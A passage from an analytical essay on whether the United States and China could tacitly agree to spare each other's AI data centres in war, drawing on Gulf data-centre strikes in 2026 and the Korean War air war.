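The host countries have not always been able to stay neutral. According to Egypt Independent, six Gulf states promised over $2 trillion in AI investments in partnership with the United States, and had to drop comparable Chinese technology in return. Helima Croft, a strategist at RBC Capital Markets, told CNN that this had aligned the region with Washington and exposed its AI sites to Iran. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington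 made investment in these sites a test of loyalty and then gave them a military use. That military use is hard to establish for the buildings Iran hit, because so little has been disclosed about their users.

Such sites could give rivals somewhere to fight without attacking each other's territory, as Korea did for American and Soviet pilots. This might help keep Tennessee and Inner Mongolia safe, but it would put the host countries in danger. Their governments would probably demand a say in any retaliation, as Britain did in 1951. They might also refuse to house military work, or insist on separate buildings for it.

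### Unequal exposure

Reciprocity works best if both sides have about as much to lose, but the United States has much more to lose than China. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If a war destroyed both, the United States would lose about 14 times as much computing power as China. A Chinese government that feared falling permanently behind might even welcome the exchange because it would narrow the American lead, in which case the threat of mutual strikes would not deter it.

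But China would find its loss harder to replace. Epoch AI points out that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, the main American designer, and that its best ones use more energy for the same work. Horinger could therefore matter more to China than one larger site matters to the United States. The two sides also need not fear losing the same kind of target, so China might spare American data centres to protect its own ports or power stations.

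The two countries' means of attack are also unequal. The United States has stealth bombers and long-range cruise missiles that could probably reach Inner Mongolia. China has few conventional weapons that could reach Tennessee, and American commanders might mistake a conventional long-range missile for a nuclear one. So if Colossus 2 survived a war undamaged, that alone would be weak evidence of a bargain.

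### Attacks that nobody sees

A government can respond to a breach only if it knows that one has happened. Even a missile strike can leave doubt for a while, as the conflicting accounts from Bahrain in July showed. CNN later reported satellite images of extensive damage to the Amazon site, so outsiders could check part of Iran's claim. A cyberattack may leave no damage that satellites can see. Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a Russian data centre with military links in 2024, according to Asia Times, and that loss became public. But if an intruder quietly spoiled a training run, the company might mistake the sabotage for an error by its own engineers.

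Hackers also cross borders without the signs that made the Yalu useful as a boundary. An F-86 over Manchuria was visible on radar, and both governments knew which side of the river it was on. An attack on a Chinese data centre could pass through computers in several other countries, so investigators might need weeks to trace it and might still disagree about its source.

Any tacit limit between the United States and China would therefore probably have to cover bombs, missiles and physical sabotage but not hacking. The Korean air war offers some support for this, since Soviet pilots fought in secret for more than two years while the larger limits held. If Carson's theory is right, both governments might keep quiet about a cyberattack to avoid public pressure for revenge. Silence would be harder if the target was a private company that had to inform its customers and shareholders. Silence would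 also be dangerous if the victim thought the intrusion was preparation for a bombing raid, because a disabled cooling system can be the whole attack or the start of a larger one. In Tehran, the strike on Bank Sepah came a day after the apparent cyberattack.

### Control over forces, allies and companies

Both governments keep their long-range bombers and missiles under close central control. This is an advantage over Iran in March 2026, when RUSI could not say whether the country's leaders or a junior commander had chosen the Amazon sites. But patriotic hackers, or an ally that was losing a war, could attack a data centre without orders from either government. China and the Soviet Union could restrain Kim Il Sung by refusing him bombers, but Taiwan has its own missiles and skilled programmers, so Washington could not restrain it just by withholding equipment.

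Companies such as AWS and Alibaba decide where to run their customers' work, and may move it overnight. This problem barely existed in Korea, where air forces controlled their own airfields. If a company moved American military work into a commercial building in a third country because it had spare capacity there, China might mistake this for a change of policy. A government that wanted its rival to spare certain sites would need to control what companies did inside them, and would probably need to be able to prove it.

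### The temptation to strike first

The Gulf strikes suggest that an attacker gains little by hitting ordinary cloud services. Many customers lost access at first, but most resumed their work elsewhere, and Iran gained no visible military advantage. A government that expected a similar result would have little reason to start a war for it. By making their services more reliable for customers, cloud companies are also making these sites less tempting to attack.

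Frontier training is more concentrated. A large AI project would find it much harder to make up for losing its main site than a bank would for losing a few rented servers, and one damaged Emirati zone was still out of action six months after the strikes. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, said that knocking out just some of the chillers could take a site fully offline. He expected physical attacks on data centres to become more common, in the Middle East and elsewhere, as AI grows in importance.

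The temptation to strike a rival's data centres depends on what leaders believe about AI. If they think it will make their economy and army somewhat stronger each year, delaying the rival by six months is not worth risking a nuclear war. If they think the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all others, the same delay could seem worth almost any risk. In the repeated game, raising the value of a lone strike from 10 to 100 raises the weight that a side must put on the future, if it is to hold back, from 7/9 to about 0.98. A decisive lead would also end the game, since the loser could no longer punish the winner. Governments that expected this would have a reason to attack beforehand, just as players do when they know which round is the last.

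This pressure could push either side to strike first. The country that was behind might strike to stop its rival from winning, and the leading country might strike because it expected that attack. General Clark's request to bomb Manchuria in February 1953 followed similar reasoning. Eisenhower could refuse because even a successful surprise attack on Korean airfields would not have decided the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union. A president who believed that a Chinese laboratory was weeks from a permanent lead would find it harder to wait.
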